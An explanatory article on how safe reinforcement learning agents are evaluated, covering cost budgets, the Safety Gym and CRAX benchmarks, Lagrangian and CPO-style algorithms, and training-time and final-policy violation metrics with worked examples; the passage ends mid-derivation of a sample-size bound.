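# Measuring constraint satisfaction and safety–performance tradeoffs in safe reinforcement learning research

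## What is measured when a safe reinforcement learning agent is evaluated?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the action helped with the task. It repeats this over many runs of limited length, called episodes, and the sum of the rewards in one episode is the return. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent trained on reward alone moves towards whatever policy earns the most, so it has no incentive to go around a fragile object on the shortest path to its goal.

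Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) is the study of how to get good performance while respecting safety requirements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, applies the term to both learning and deploying a policy. In the most common set-up, the environment emits a cost at each step alongside the reward. The cost is a number that records unsafe behaviour, and its sum over one episode is the episodic cost.

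A simpler approach would be to subtract the cost, multiplied by some weight w, from the reward and train as usual. Suppose a robot has three possible policies. A fast one has a return of 30 and a cost of 60 per episode, a careful one has a return of 22 and a cost of 20, and standing still has zero return and zero cost. The fast policy then scores 30 − 60w and the careful one 22 − 20w. The fast policy scores highest if w is below 0.2, and standing still scores highest if w is above 1.1. A designer who wants the careful policy needs a weight between these values, but cannot work out that range from the safety requirement before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make this argument for keeping reward and cost separate in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add that even a well-chosen fixed weight does not account for what the agent does while it is still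 learning.

### A constraint on an average

The standard alternative is to state the limit directly. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward, a cost, and a limit on the cost, which is the cost budget d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The problem is to find

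$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where π is a policy, J_R(π) its expected return and J_C(π) its expected episodic cost. A policy that meets the condition is feasible. With a budget of 25, the careful policy in the example is the best feasible one of the three, and nobody has to guess a weight.

J_C is an expected cost, a mean over all the episodes that a policy would produce, so the constraint doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. If the robot chooses at random at the start of each episode, taking the fast policy one time in eight and the careful one otherwise, its mean cost is 60/8 + 20 × 7/8 = 25, exactly on budget, and its mean return is 23, which beats the careful policy's 22. Given these options, the best solution to the constrained problem is therefore an agent that goes far over budget in one episode out of eight.

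*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including several that are stricter than a limit on expected cumulative cost. One requires every episode to stay within the budget with probability 1, which would rule out the random mixture above. Another caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode, and others apply a limit at every time step. The limit on expected cumulative cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same form as return, so the two combine easily in one objective. Under the survey's classification, all of the constrained algorithms introduced below belong to this family, so they aim to control average cost.

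Many papers discount the sums of reward and cost, so a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines both return and cost this way. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the start of an episode counts in full, while one 500 steps later counts for less than 0.01. An agent that incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps has an undiscounted episodic cost of 25 and a discounted one of about 2.5. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted sum in their experiments, which is easier to interpret because a late collision does as much damage as an early one.

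### Safety Gym and a budget of 25

The same 2019 paper introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that much of the later work on measurement builds on. It has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane with one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot can be given any of three tasks: move to a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box to a series of positions (Push). The reward is dense, meaning that the agent receives small rewards for progress and a bonus on completion.

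Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, but doing so incurs a cost. Vases are light objects that it must not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that it must dodge. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no constraints, and levels 1 and 2 have progressively more unsafe elements, which gives 18 constrained environments and 9 unconstrained ones for debugging. The suite randomises the layout at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The cost incurred by a fixed policy therefore varies between episodes, depending on where the hazards fall.

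In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, the cost is 1 for each step on which the agent does anything unsafe and 0 for every other step. Touching a vase while standing in a hazard still counts as 1. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps, from 0 to 1,000. The budget of d = 25 allows the agent to be unsafe on 2.5% of steps.

The budget of 25 limits the number of steps an agent spends in unsafe contact, not the number of accidents it has. A robot can use up the whole budget by taking 25 steps to cross one hazard, or by brushing against vases for one step on 25 separate occasions. The indicator also ignores severity, since one step at the edge of a hazard counts the same as one step at its centre. Because the budget is above zero, a policy that counts as safe on this benchmark may do something unsafe in every episode. Ray and colleagues describe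 the environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them, and they leave the human designer to choose the budget instead of building it into the environment.

Two later suites build on this design. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software layer under Safety Gym had lost support. It keeps the three robots and adds new ones, more tasks, camera-only observation and multi-agent settings. It was released with SafePO, a library of 16 safe RL algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors, and on three tasks that the two suites share, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium.

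CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and keeps the budget of 25, but that number does not always have the same meaning because some of the costs are graded. In the Pathway task, for instance, a walking agent incurs a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard zone, so an episodic cost of 25 is not a count of steps. Tomilin and colleagues also define their constraint with discounting but report undiscounted sums, so their test of whether a policy is safe applies to a different quantity from the one in their formal problem.

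Two episodes from their version of the Goal task illustrate reward and cost. An agent trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with a constraint went around most of the hazards and reached 31. The constrained agent reached only two fewer goals, but one pair of episodes doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

### The algorithms under test

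A handful of algorithms recur in the results, and a reader needs to know only how each one treats cost.

TRPO and PPO improve a policy in small steps and ignore safety costs. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes TRPO, which keeps each update within a "trust region" around the current policy. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips the training objective so that large changes in an action's probability bring no extra gain. Safe RL studies use both as unconstrained baselines, which give an idea of the return available, and the cost incurred, when training ignores safety.

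TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian train on return minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight called the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes λ by a step size times the difference between average cost and budget, but never lets it drop below zero. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 25, a batch that averages 60 raises λ by 0.35, and a batch that averages 20 lowers it by 0.05.

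The weakness of this rule is delay. Because λ accumulates past violations, it starts low while the agent is learning to be fast and stays high for some time after the cost has come down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a run in which the cost and multiplier swing up and down throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of phase. Their variant, based on a common engineering controller called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), damps the swings by adding terms for the current size of the violation and how the cost is changing. The swings matter a good deal for evaluation because two runs can end with the same cost after very different histories.

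At each update, CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, searches within a trust region for the best policy that also satisfies an estimate of the cost constraint, without using a slowly adapting multiplier. FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), approaches the same problem in two steps. It first solves for the best constrained update among all possible policies, then finds the neural network policy closest to it, which avoids some of the approximations in CPO. P3O, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), keeps PPO's objective and adds clipped penalty terms for violating the constraint.

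It might seem that an algorithm with a proof behind it would need less testing. CPO does come with a bound. Its idealised update can exceed the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. Take γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The permitted excess is then about 1,400 times ε, and an ε of 0.1 already gives 140. Under that discount factor, a cost of 0 or 1 per step cannot add up to more than 100, so in this case the bound excludes nothing. Wachi and colleagues, in their overview of methods, list no theoretical guarantee of safety for any of the six constrained algorithms described here, either during training or after it. Whether they keep to a budget is something that researchers have to find out by running them.

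### Four separate questions

An evaluation can measure how much harm the agent did while learning, how safe the finished policy is, how much reward that policy earns, and how reliably the algorithm produces such a policy. An algorithm can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

A training run can produce a feasible policy even if the agent exceeded its cost budget over the run as a whole. If the average episodic cost is 100 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, with a budget of 25, the final policy is feasible, but the agent averaged 60 per episode, more than twice the budget. This excess is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot learning on a factory floor would have done damage during the first half. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, so they recommend reporting the cost rate (total training cost divided by the number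 of steps) alongside the average return and average episodic cost.

Evaluations need to report return alongside cost because an agent can easily be safe without doing its task. In Safety Gym, a robot that never moves satisfies every cost limit as long as nothing runs into it. A return of 22 also doesn't mean much by itself, since each task has its own scale, so researchers compare it with the return of unconstrained baselines.

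Measuring an algorithm's reliability requires training it several times, because each run depends on random choices, fixed by a number called the seed, and the same algorithm can produce a good policy with one seed and a poor one with another. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this reliability separately from the safety of the policies themselves. The experimenters trained each method with ten seeds, picked one saved policy per seed and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes, counting an episode as safe only if every state in it met every constraint. They report the share of safe episodes among all 10,000 and the lowest share for any one seed. If nine of the ten policies are safe in every episode and the tenth is safe in 900 of its 1,000, the overall share is 99% and the lowest is 90%. Someone who trains that algorithm once has roughly a one in ten chance of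 getting a policy that is unsafe in about 10% of episodes.

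## How should violations during training be counted?

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to measure how unsafe an agent was during training. Ray and colleagues describe two approaches in earlier papers. Some researchers plotted each method's expected cost over training and preferred curves with fewer or smaller spikes above the cost limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training and compared the totals.

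The total number of violations during training is easy to interpret, but it grows with the length of the run. In the Safety Gym experiments, the Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million. An agent that exactly meets the budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode accumulates 250,000 unsafe steps in the shorter run and 2.5 million in the longer one.

### Cost rate

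Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate instead, which does not grow with the length of a run. With cₜ as the cost at step t and N as the number of environment steps, it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t.$$

They call the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defend it on several grounds. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and runs of different lengths can be compared. If every episode has T steps, the cost rate ρ also shows whether the average training episode stayed within the budget d, which is true exactly when ρT ≤ d. With T = 1,000 and d = 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

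Cost rate is an imperfect way to compare training runs of different lengths, because a long run can dilute a bad start. An agent that takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.1 after one million steps and 0.01 after ten million, though the number of unsafe steps has not changed.

Whether to include the costs of episodes that stayed within budget is more debatable. Ray and colleagues include them because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they defend constraints by arguing that safety has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. If so, an agent that averages a cost of 5 per episode during training is not meaningfully safer than one that averages 20, despite the fourfold difference in their cost rates. I don't think either argument holds for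 every kind of cost.

A broken vase is a loss even if the budget allows it, but a motor that runs slightly warm may do no harm until its temperature passes a limit.

Ray and colleagues also acknowledge a more serious defect, which is that a run with widely swinging costs can have the same cost rate as one with constant costs, although the swings are clearly less desirable. Consider three imaginary runs, each with 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 and ten evenly spaced checkpoints that give the average episodic cost over the preceding tenth of training. Run A costs 20 at every checkpoint. Run B alternates between 0 and 40. Run C costs 100 at the first checkpoint and about 11 at each of the other nine.

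| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cumulative violation, as a fraction of the budget | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of checkpoints over budget | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average excess while over budget | none | 15 | 75 |

The three runs have the same total cost and cost rate. All three pass the test ρT ≤ d, although B was over budget for half of its training and C started at four times the budget.

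### Counting only the excess

CRAX includes a measure that separates A from the other two. Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation as

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat{C}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt,$$

where Ĉ(t) is the episodic cost after t steps of training, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. Taking the maximum with zero means that a period under budget cannot make up for a period over it. Run B exceeds the budget by 15 at five checkpoints and by nothing at the other five, so its average excess is 7.5, or 0.3 of the budget.

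Run C also scores 0.3, because a single excess of 75 averages to 7.5 over ten checkpoints. CumViol is the share of training spent over budget, multiplied by the average excess during that time and divided by d. For B that is 0.5 × 15/25, and for C it is 0.1 × 75/25. Rare large violations and frequent small ones can therefore get the same score, so a reader needs the frequency and the magnitude separately to tell them apart.

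In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) update the Lagrange multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that estimates disturbances as they happen and compensates for them. They report each measure separately, claiming reductions of up to 74% in violation rates, 89% in violation magnitudes and 67% in average costs. The average cost figure is the hardest to interpret, because cost can fall a long way in periods when the agent was already within budget.

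CumViol ignores any cost within the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode scores zero, and so does one that never does anything unsafe, although over 10,000 episodes the first takes 250,000 more unsafe steps. The cost rate distinguishes these two agents, which is a good reason to report both metrics.

The violation count also depends on which data it uses. Ray and colleagues want a training-time measure to cover everything the agent did while learning, not just its behaviour in separate tests. Tomilin and colleagues compute CumViol from evaluations of the policy at checkpoints during training. If the agent acts more randomly when exploring than when evaluated, CumViol misses the accidents that the extra randomness causes. Averaging over the episodes at a checkpoint also brings back some of the cancellation that the formula is meant to prevent.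 If half of the episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 48, the average is 24, which is within the limit, so the checkpoint adds nothing to the total.

### The same problem in theory

Theoretical work on learning algorithms measures performance by regret, which adds up how far the algorithm fell short of some standard over the whole of training. For a cost constraint and K episodes, there are two natural definitions:

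$$R_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big), \qquad R_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d,\;0\big),$$

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. Signed regret lets an episode under budget cancel an episode over it, and positive-part regret does not. If each checkpoint in the table stands for one episode, runs A and B both have a signed regret of −50, while their positive-part regrets are 0 and 75.

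Cost rate should be grouped with signed regret. If every episode has T steps, the observed costs minus the budgets sum to K(ρT − d), so a run passes the cost-rate test exactly when this signed total is zero or less.

The Lagrangian algorithms have a built-in connection to signed regret too. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the multiplier λ is its starting value plus the step size α times the sum of all past violations, with under-budget episodes entering as negative numbers. Keeping λ from dropping below zero can only make it larger than this sum. If Cₖ is the observed cost of episode k, and λ never rises above some value λₘₐₓ, then

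$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\alpha}.$$

If λ stays below 5 and the step size is 0.01, the signed total can never exceed 500. After 10,000 episodes, the average signed violation is therefore at most 0.05 per episode, and this bound shrinks as training continues.

An agent that alternates forever between episode costs of 10 and 40 satisfies the same inequality, so the inequality does not prove safety. The agent's signed violations cancel exactly and λ moves up and down by 0.15, but half of its episodes are over budget by 15 however long it trains. A bound on positive-part regret that grows more slowly than K would rule this out, because the average excess per episode would have to shrink towards zero.

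A bound on signed regret is still useful. Suppose an engineer saves every policy from training and picks one at random at the start of each new episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the individual policies' expected costs, so the mixture is feasible if signed regret is zero or less. However, the last policy, which is usually the one people deploy, may be infeasible even then.

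### How often the agent breaks the budget, and for how long

Swings like those of run B result from delay in the multiplier. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) try to shorten the recovery from each swing. Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, adds a correction to the Lagrangian update whenever the cost is over budget. To measure the effect, they divide training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps and compare each epoch's average episodic cost with the budget.

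Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the cost is over budget. Time to safety is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within budget. Reward preservation is how much of its return the agent keeps while it recovers. A value near 1 means that it keeps nearly all of it.

Their violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, which in these experiments is 150 epochs, or 3 million steps. Under the same rule, run C has a violation frequency of zero, because it was over budget only at the start, while B's rises from 0.5 to 4/7, or about 0.57. Leaving out early training makes sense for studying whether an algorithm is stable once it has learned the basics, but not for estimating total harm, since agents are often least safe at the start.

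Violation frequency also ignores the size of each violation. With a cost limit of 25, an epoch that averages 25.1 counts the same as one that averages 250. This matters because a good constrained algorithm often runs close to the limit. On the four navigation tasks that Belouadah and colleagues tested, CSPO finished with average costs between 23.4 and 24.4, so a rise of less than two would push an epoch over the limit. An algorithm that settled at exactly 25, with equal noise in both directions, would exceed the limit in half of its epochs, but only by trivial amounts.

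Time to safety, the average length of a violation, can improve when a run gets worse. A run with one violation lasting ten epochs has a time to safety of 10. If it had ten further violations of one epoch each, the average would fall to 20/11, or about 1.8. Belouadah and colleagues guard against mistaking this for an improvement by plotting time to safety against violation frequency.

They report that CSPO had consistently low violation frequency and short recovery times on their nine tasks, although it did not recover fastest on every task. To find out why, they sorted its violations by how sharply the cost responded to small changes in the policy. On the Humanoid task, recovery took an average of 2.33 epochs where the response was flat and 6.17 where it was steep. The figures were 3.63 and 5.25 for Ant, and 4.19 and 7.45 for HalfCheetah. CSPO makes gentler corrections where the response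 is steep to avoid overshooting, so a longer recovery can be deliberate. Reward preservation stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 in all six cases. The results come from five seeds, and the same researchers designed both the metrics and the algorithm, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

### Unsafe steps in a row

None of the measures so far depends on the order of steps within an episode, so one long stay in a hazard can count the same as many brief entries. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is more harmful and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary is.

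Their alternative is expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they find the longest streak of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. A streak of 8 steps in a 50-step episode gives 0.16, and a streak of 3 gives 0.06. They then take the largest value in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects:

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{\text{longest unsafe streak in } \tau}{\text{length of } \tau},$$

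where D is the batch and τ an episode in it. EMCC is the average of these batch values. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and keep only the highest values, the top 10% in their Safety-Gymnasium results, to concentrate on the riskiest behaviour.

Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC partly on Circle2D, a small environment of their own in which the reward draws the agent towards the centre of an unsafe circle. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the cost budget is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average, both had a cost rate of 0.11. But over successive thirds of training, CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 to 0.31 to 0.20, while WCSAC's went from 0.56 to 0.57 to 0.50. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's finished policy averaged a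 cost of 8.28, well over budget, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01 and earned a higher return.

An agent can have a low EMCC even when it no longer avoids unsafe states. On the same level, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training, at 0.19, because it had settled on the shortest path straight through the unsafe region. Its final cost was 9, and nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give an EMCC of 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise this pattern and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where a constant cost above the budget reveals such a policy.

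The number of episodes per batch also affects comparisons between types of algorithm. On a version of Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian collects 20 episodes per batch, while SAC-Lagrangian, which learns from a store of past experience, collects one. A maximum over 20 episodes tends to be larger than a maximum over one, even if the agents behave identically. Suppose 2% of episodes contain a streak of 0.5 and the rest a streak of 0.1. With one episode per batch, the top 10% of batches average 0.18. With 20, about a third of batches contain a streak of 0.5, so the top 10% average 0.5.

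In the last third of training on that task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.17 and an EMCC of 0.58, while SAC-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.33 and an EMCC of 0.21. Eckel and colleagues take the EMCC values as evidence that SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely, despite its higher cost rate, but batch size may account for part of the gap. In the Circle2D comparison, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, so the bias works against CPO and makes CPO's lower EMCC more convincing. All these results average only three seeds.

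### Speed and violation in CRAX

An algorithm might learn faster by taking more risks, so Tomilin and colleagues pair CumViol with a measure of learning speed called reward efficiency. This is the average return over all of training, divided by the best final return among the compared constrained methods on that task. An agent whose return rises in a straight line from zero to that best value scores 0.5, and one that gets there sooner scores higher. They computed both measures for four algorithms on the easiest level of each of the eight CRAX tasks, with ten seeds each.

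P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID variant. It also had the highest cumulative violation, or tied for the highest, on every task except Point Circle. All four algorithms tied at zero on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where none ever went over budget, so P3O was strictly the worst on at most five tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the entire budget.

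FOCOPS had the highest reward efficiency on Reacher Reach, Point Goal and Point Push, but its cumulative violation was lower than P3O's on all three. These results therefore do not show that fast learning requires more violations.

Humanoid Velocity shows most clearly how final results can hide violations during training. Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget during training, but all four met it at the end, so a table of finished policies would list all four as safe. FOCOPS's compliance during training is less impressive because it barely learned the task, and a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to exceed a velocity limit.

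The comparison between PPO-Lagrangian and its PID variant is more informative. Their final results were similar, but the PID variant had less cumulative violation on every task where either method exceeded the budget, as its designers intended.

On Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Ray and colleagues describe a similar limit for standard algorithms that have neither a model of the environment nor a memory of past experience. These algorithms must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, so they may be unable to achieve zero cumulative violation on some tasks.

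### Do violations in a simulator matter?

Ray and colleagues write that unsafe exploration is usually not a concern when all training takes place in a simulator. If only the finished policy will control a real machine, P3O's training violations on Humanoid Velocity do no harm, and its faster learning is an advantage.

Some methods deliberately allow violations early in training. Zhang and colleagues give their algorithm a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget. For an agent that starts at a steady cost of 60 with a budget of 25, the target after time t is 25 + 35(1 + ct)e^(−ct), where c sets the speed. The target is about 51 when ct = 1 and about 32 when ct = 3. An agent that follows this schedule exactly still accumulates cumulative violation, because CumViol compares its cost with 25 from the beginning. In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained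 a policy with no constraint for the first half of training, then switched to a constrained algorithm. This helped on one of the tasks they tried, Walker Pathway. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS was over budget after the switch.

The opposing argument is that a simulator can serve as a rehearsal for training on a real system. Ray and colleagues expected more training to happen on real systems because some things, especially human behaviour, are hard to simulate well. A simulated benchmark can compare how much harm different algorithms would do if they learned on the real system, without causing that harm.

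The scale of these experiments limits how literally that comparison can be taken. A CRAX run lasts 500 million steps, and its humanoid robot acts every 0.015 seconds, so one run corresponds to about 87 days of continuous operation. Few engineers would let a physical robot learn to walk from scratch for that long. They would more plausibly train in simulation first and continue on hardware, so only the violations after the switch would do damage. Cumulative violation over the whole run combines the two stages. A realistic estimate of harm on hardware would also have to include tuning runs, which none of these measures count.

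Violations late in training are informative about the finished policy, even for an agent that will only train in simulation. Run B's cost is 0 at its ninth checkpoint and 40 at its tenth, so training to the end produces a policy 60% over budget, while stopping one checkpoint earlier would have produced a feasible one. For judging the finished policy, the frequency of violations in the later part of training is more useful than the cost rate, which is 0.02 for both run B and the perfectly steady run A.

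## When can a trained policy be said to satisfy its constraint?

Researchers check whether a trained policy is feasible by running it for some number of episodes and averaging the costs. Because the constraint limits only the average, a policy that few engineers would call safe can pass this test.

Suppose the budget is 25. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10%. Both average 20, so both are feasible, and a table of mean costs would not distinguish them. The violation rate, which is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget, is 0 for A and 10% for B. The excess cost is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget, counting those within budget as zero. It is 0 for A and 0.1 × (200 − 25) = 17.5 for B.

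A limit on mean cost only weakly constrains the violation rate. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes costing 25 or more cannot exceed the mean divided by 25, which is 80% for a mean of 20. A policy could exceed a budget of 25 in 76% of episodes and still average 19.8, if it incurred a cost of 26 in those episodes and none in the rest. A limit on the mean also does little to limit the severity of violations. In Safety Gym, where an episode can cost up to 1,000, a policy could spend one whole episode in fifty inside hazards and still average 20 if the other episodes cost nothing.

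Even a well-trained policy can have a high violation rate, because good constrained algorithms tend to keep average cost close to the budget. If a policy's episode costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 10, about 46% of episodes exceed a budget of 25.

One way to make violations rare is to set a tiny budget. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one, while a budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, argue that many safety-critical tasks need a finished policy with zero cost, but that agents trained with an episodic budget near zero often either fail to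 improve at the task or exceed the budget anyway. With thousands of steps in an episode, such a budget is easy to exceed, and it is hard to tell which action caused the violation.

They instead constrain the agent at every state it visits, requiring the expected discounted future cost from that state to be at most 0.1. This is much stricter than a budget of 25, but it still limits an expectation. With γ = 0.99, an agent with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe at each step has an expected discounted future cost of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, exactly the limit. About 63% of its 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one unsafe step.

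### Frequency and severity can disagree

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports violation rate and excess cost alongside mean cost. In safe in-context RL, a network with fixed weights must handle tasks it did not see in training. It can improve between episodes only because its input includes a record of its earlier actions and their results.

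The three methods compared are all built on transformers, the type of network used in language models. Safe AD (Safe Algorithm Distillation) learns to imitate a teacher that searches for the hidden task and then exploits what it finds. Safe AD also receives the remaining budget as an input at every step. A-Lag adds a predictor of each action's immediate cost and makes costly actions less likely, by an amount that depends on a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier starts at zero and is updated by the usual rule, but after every test episode instead of during training. CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) takes a target return and a budget as inputs, but it was not designed to adapt to unseen tasks over repeated episodes.

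In two of the five environments, HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated robot has to run forward without breaking a speed limit that it cannot observe. Each environment has 30 test tasks with new speed limits. Each method was trained with three seeds and tested in 15 ten-episode deployments per task, for a total of 4,500 test episodes per seed in each environment. Each deployment had its own budget, drawn at random between 0 and 15, and the draws were the same for all methods. We can't tell from a mean cost pooled over these deployments whether a method kept to its budgets, because a cost of 4 is within a budget of 10 but violates a budget of 2.

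| Task | Method | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average overshoot in a violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.46 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 0.158 | 1.99 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 284.9 | 22.06 | 0.239 | 20.2 | 85 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.17 | 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.23 | 12 |
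| Ant | CDT | 387.0 | 43.24 | 0.364 | 40.5 | 111 |

Like cumulative violation during training, excess cost is a frequency multiplied by an average size, so dividing it by the violation rate gives the last column. Kwon and colleagues use this to explain why violation rate and excess cost can disagree. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but went over budget more often, by a smaller amount each time. In Ant it went over budget about half as often as Safe AD and about twice as far, so their excess costs were nearly equal. CDT and Safe AD had almost the same violation rate in Ant, yet a typical CDT violation was about 18 times as large. (Kwon and colleagues modified CDT and did not tune it separately, so its row illustrates the metrics better than it tests the method.)

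Some of these differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The gap in mean cost in HalfCheetah is only 0.11. A-Lag had the higher cost in one of the three seeds, and a 95% interval for the gap that accounts for the choice of test tasks includes zero. The safer conclusion is that the two methods had about the same mean cost but different patterns of violation.

Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag in Ant with its multiplier fixed at zero, and the violation rate was already down to 0.210. The multiplier accounts for only 0.026 of the 0.172 gap between A-Lag and Safe AD. Ordinary variation between two separately trained networks could explain the rest.

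Comparing A-Lag with and without its multiplier is less confounded because the weights are identical. In Ant, switching the multiplier on lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08 and the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. The intervals for the changes in violation rate and mean cost both exclude zero. The multiplier is intended to reduce cost, but it made violations rarer and larger, so it would have looked successful if only the violation rate had been measured.

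A policy can also have a low violation rate because it fails to do the task. In DarkRoom, a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, CDT had the lowest violation rate, 0.108, compared with 0.180 for A-Lag and 0.229 for Safe AD. But its final return was only 0.010, compared with 0.832 for A-Lag and 0.894 for Safe AD, because it had never learned to find the goal.

The safety figures cover every episode of a deployment, including the first, before the robot has discovered the speed limit, whereas the final return covers only the last three episodes. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's lead of 11.8 in final return disappears when returns are averaged over the whole deployment (242.6 against 242.5). Costs in both running tasks fall sharply after the first episode, so the pooled violation rates combine violations made while discovering the limit with those made afterwards. Someone planning to run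 the robot for a thousand episodes would want separate figures for the later ones.

Whether the frequency or the size of violations matters more depends on the harm they cause. Excess cost is the better guide when damage grows with the overshoot, as it may for motor wear, while the violation rate is better when any overshoot triggers an emergency shutdown.

### How many test episodes does a claim need?

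Suppose that a policy violates its budget with probability p in each episode. The chance that n independent episodes contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

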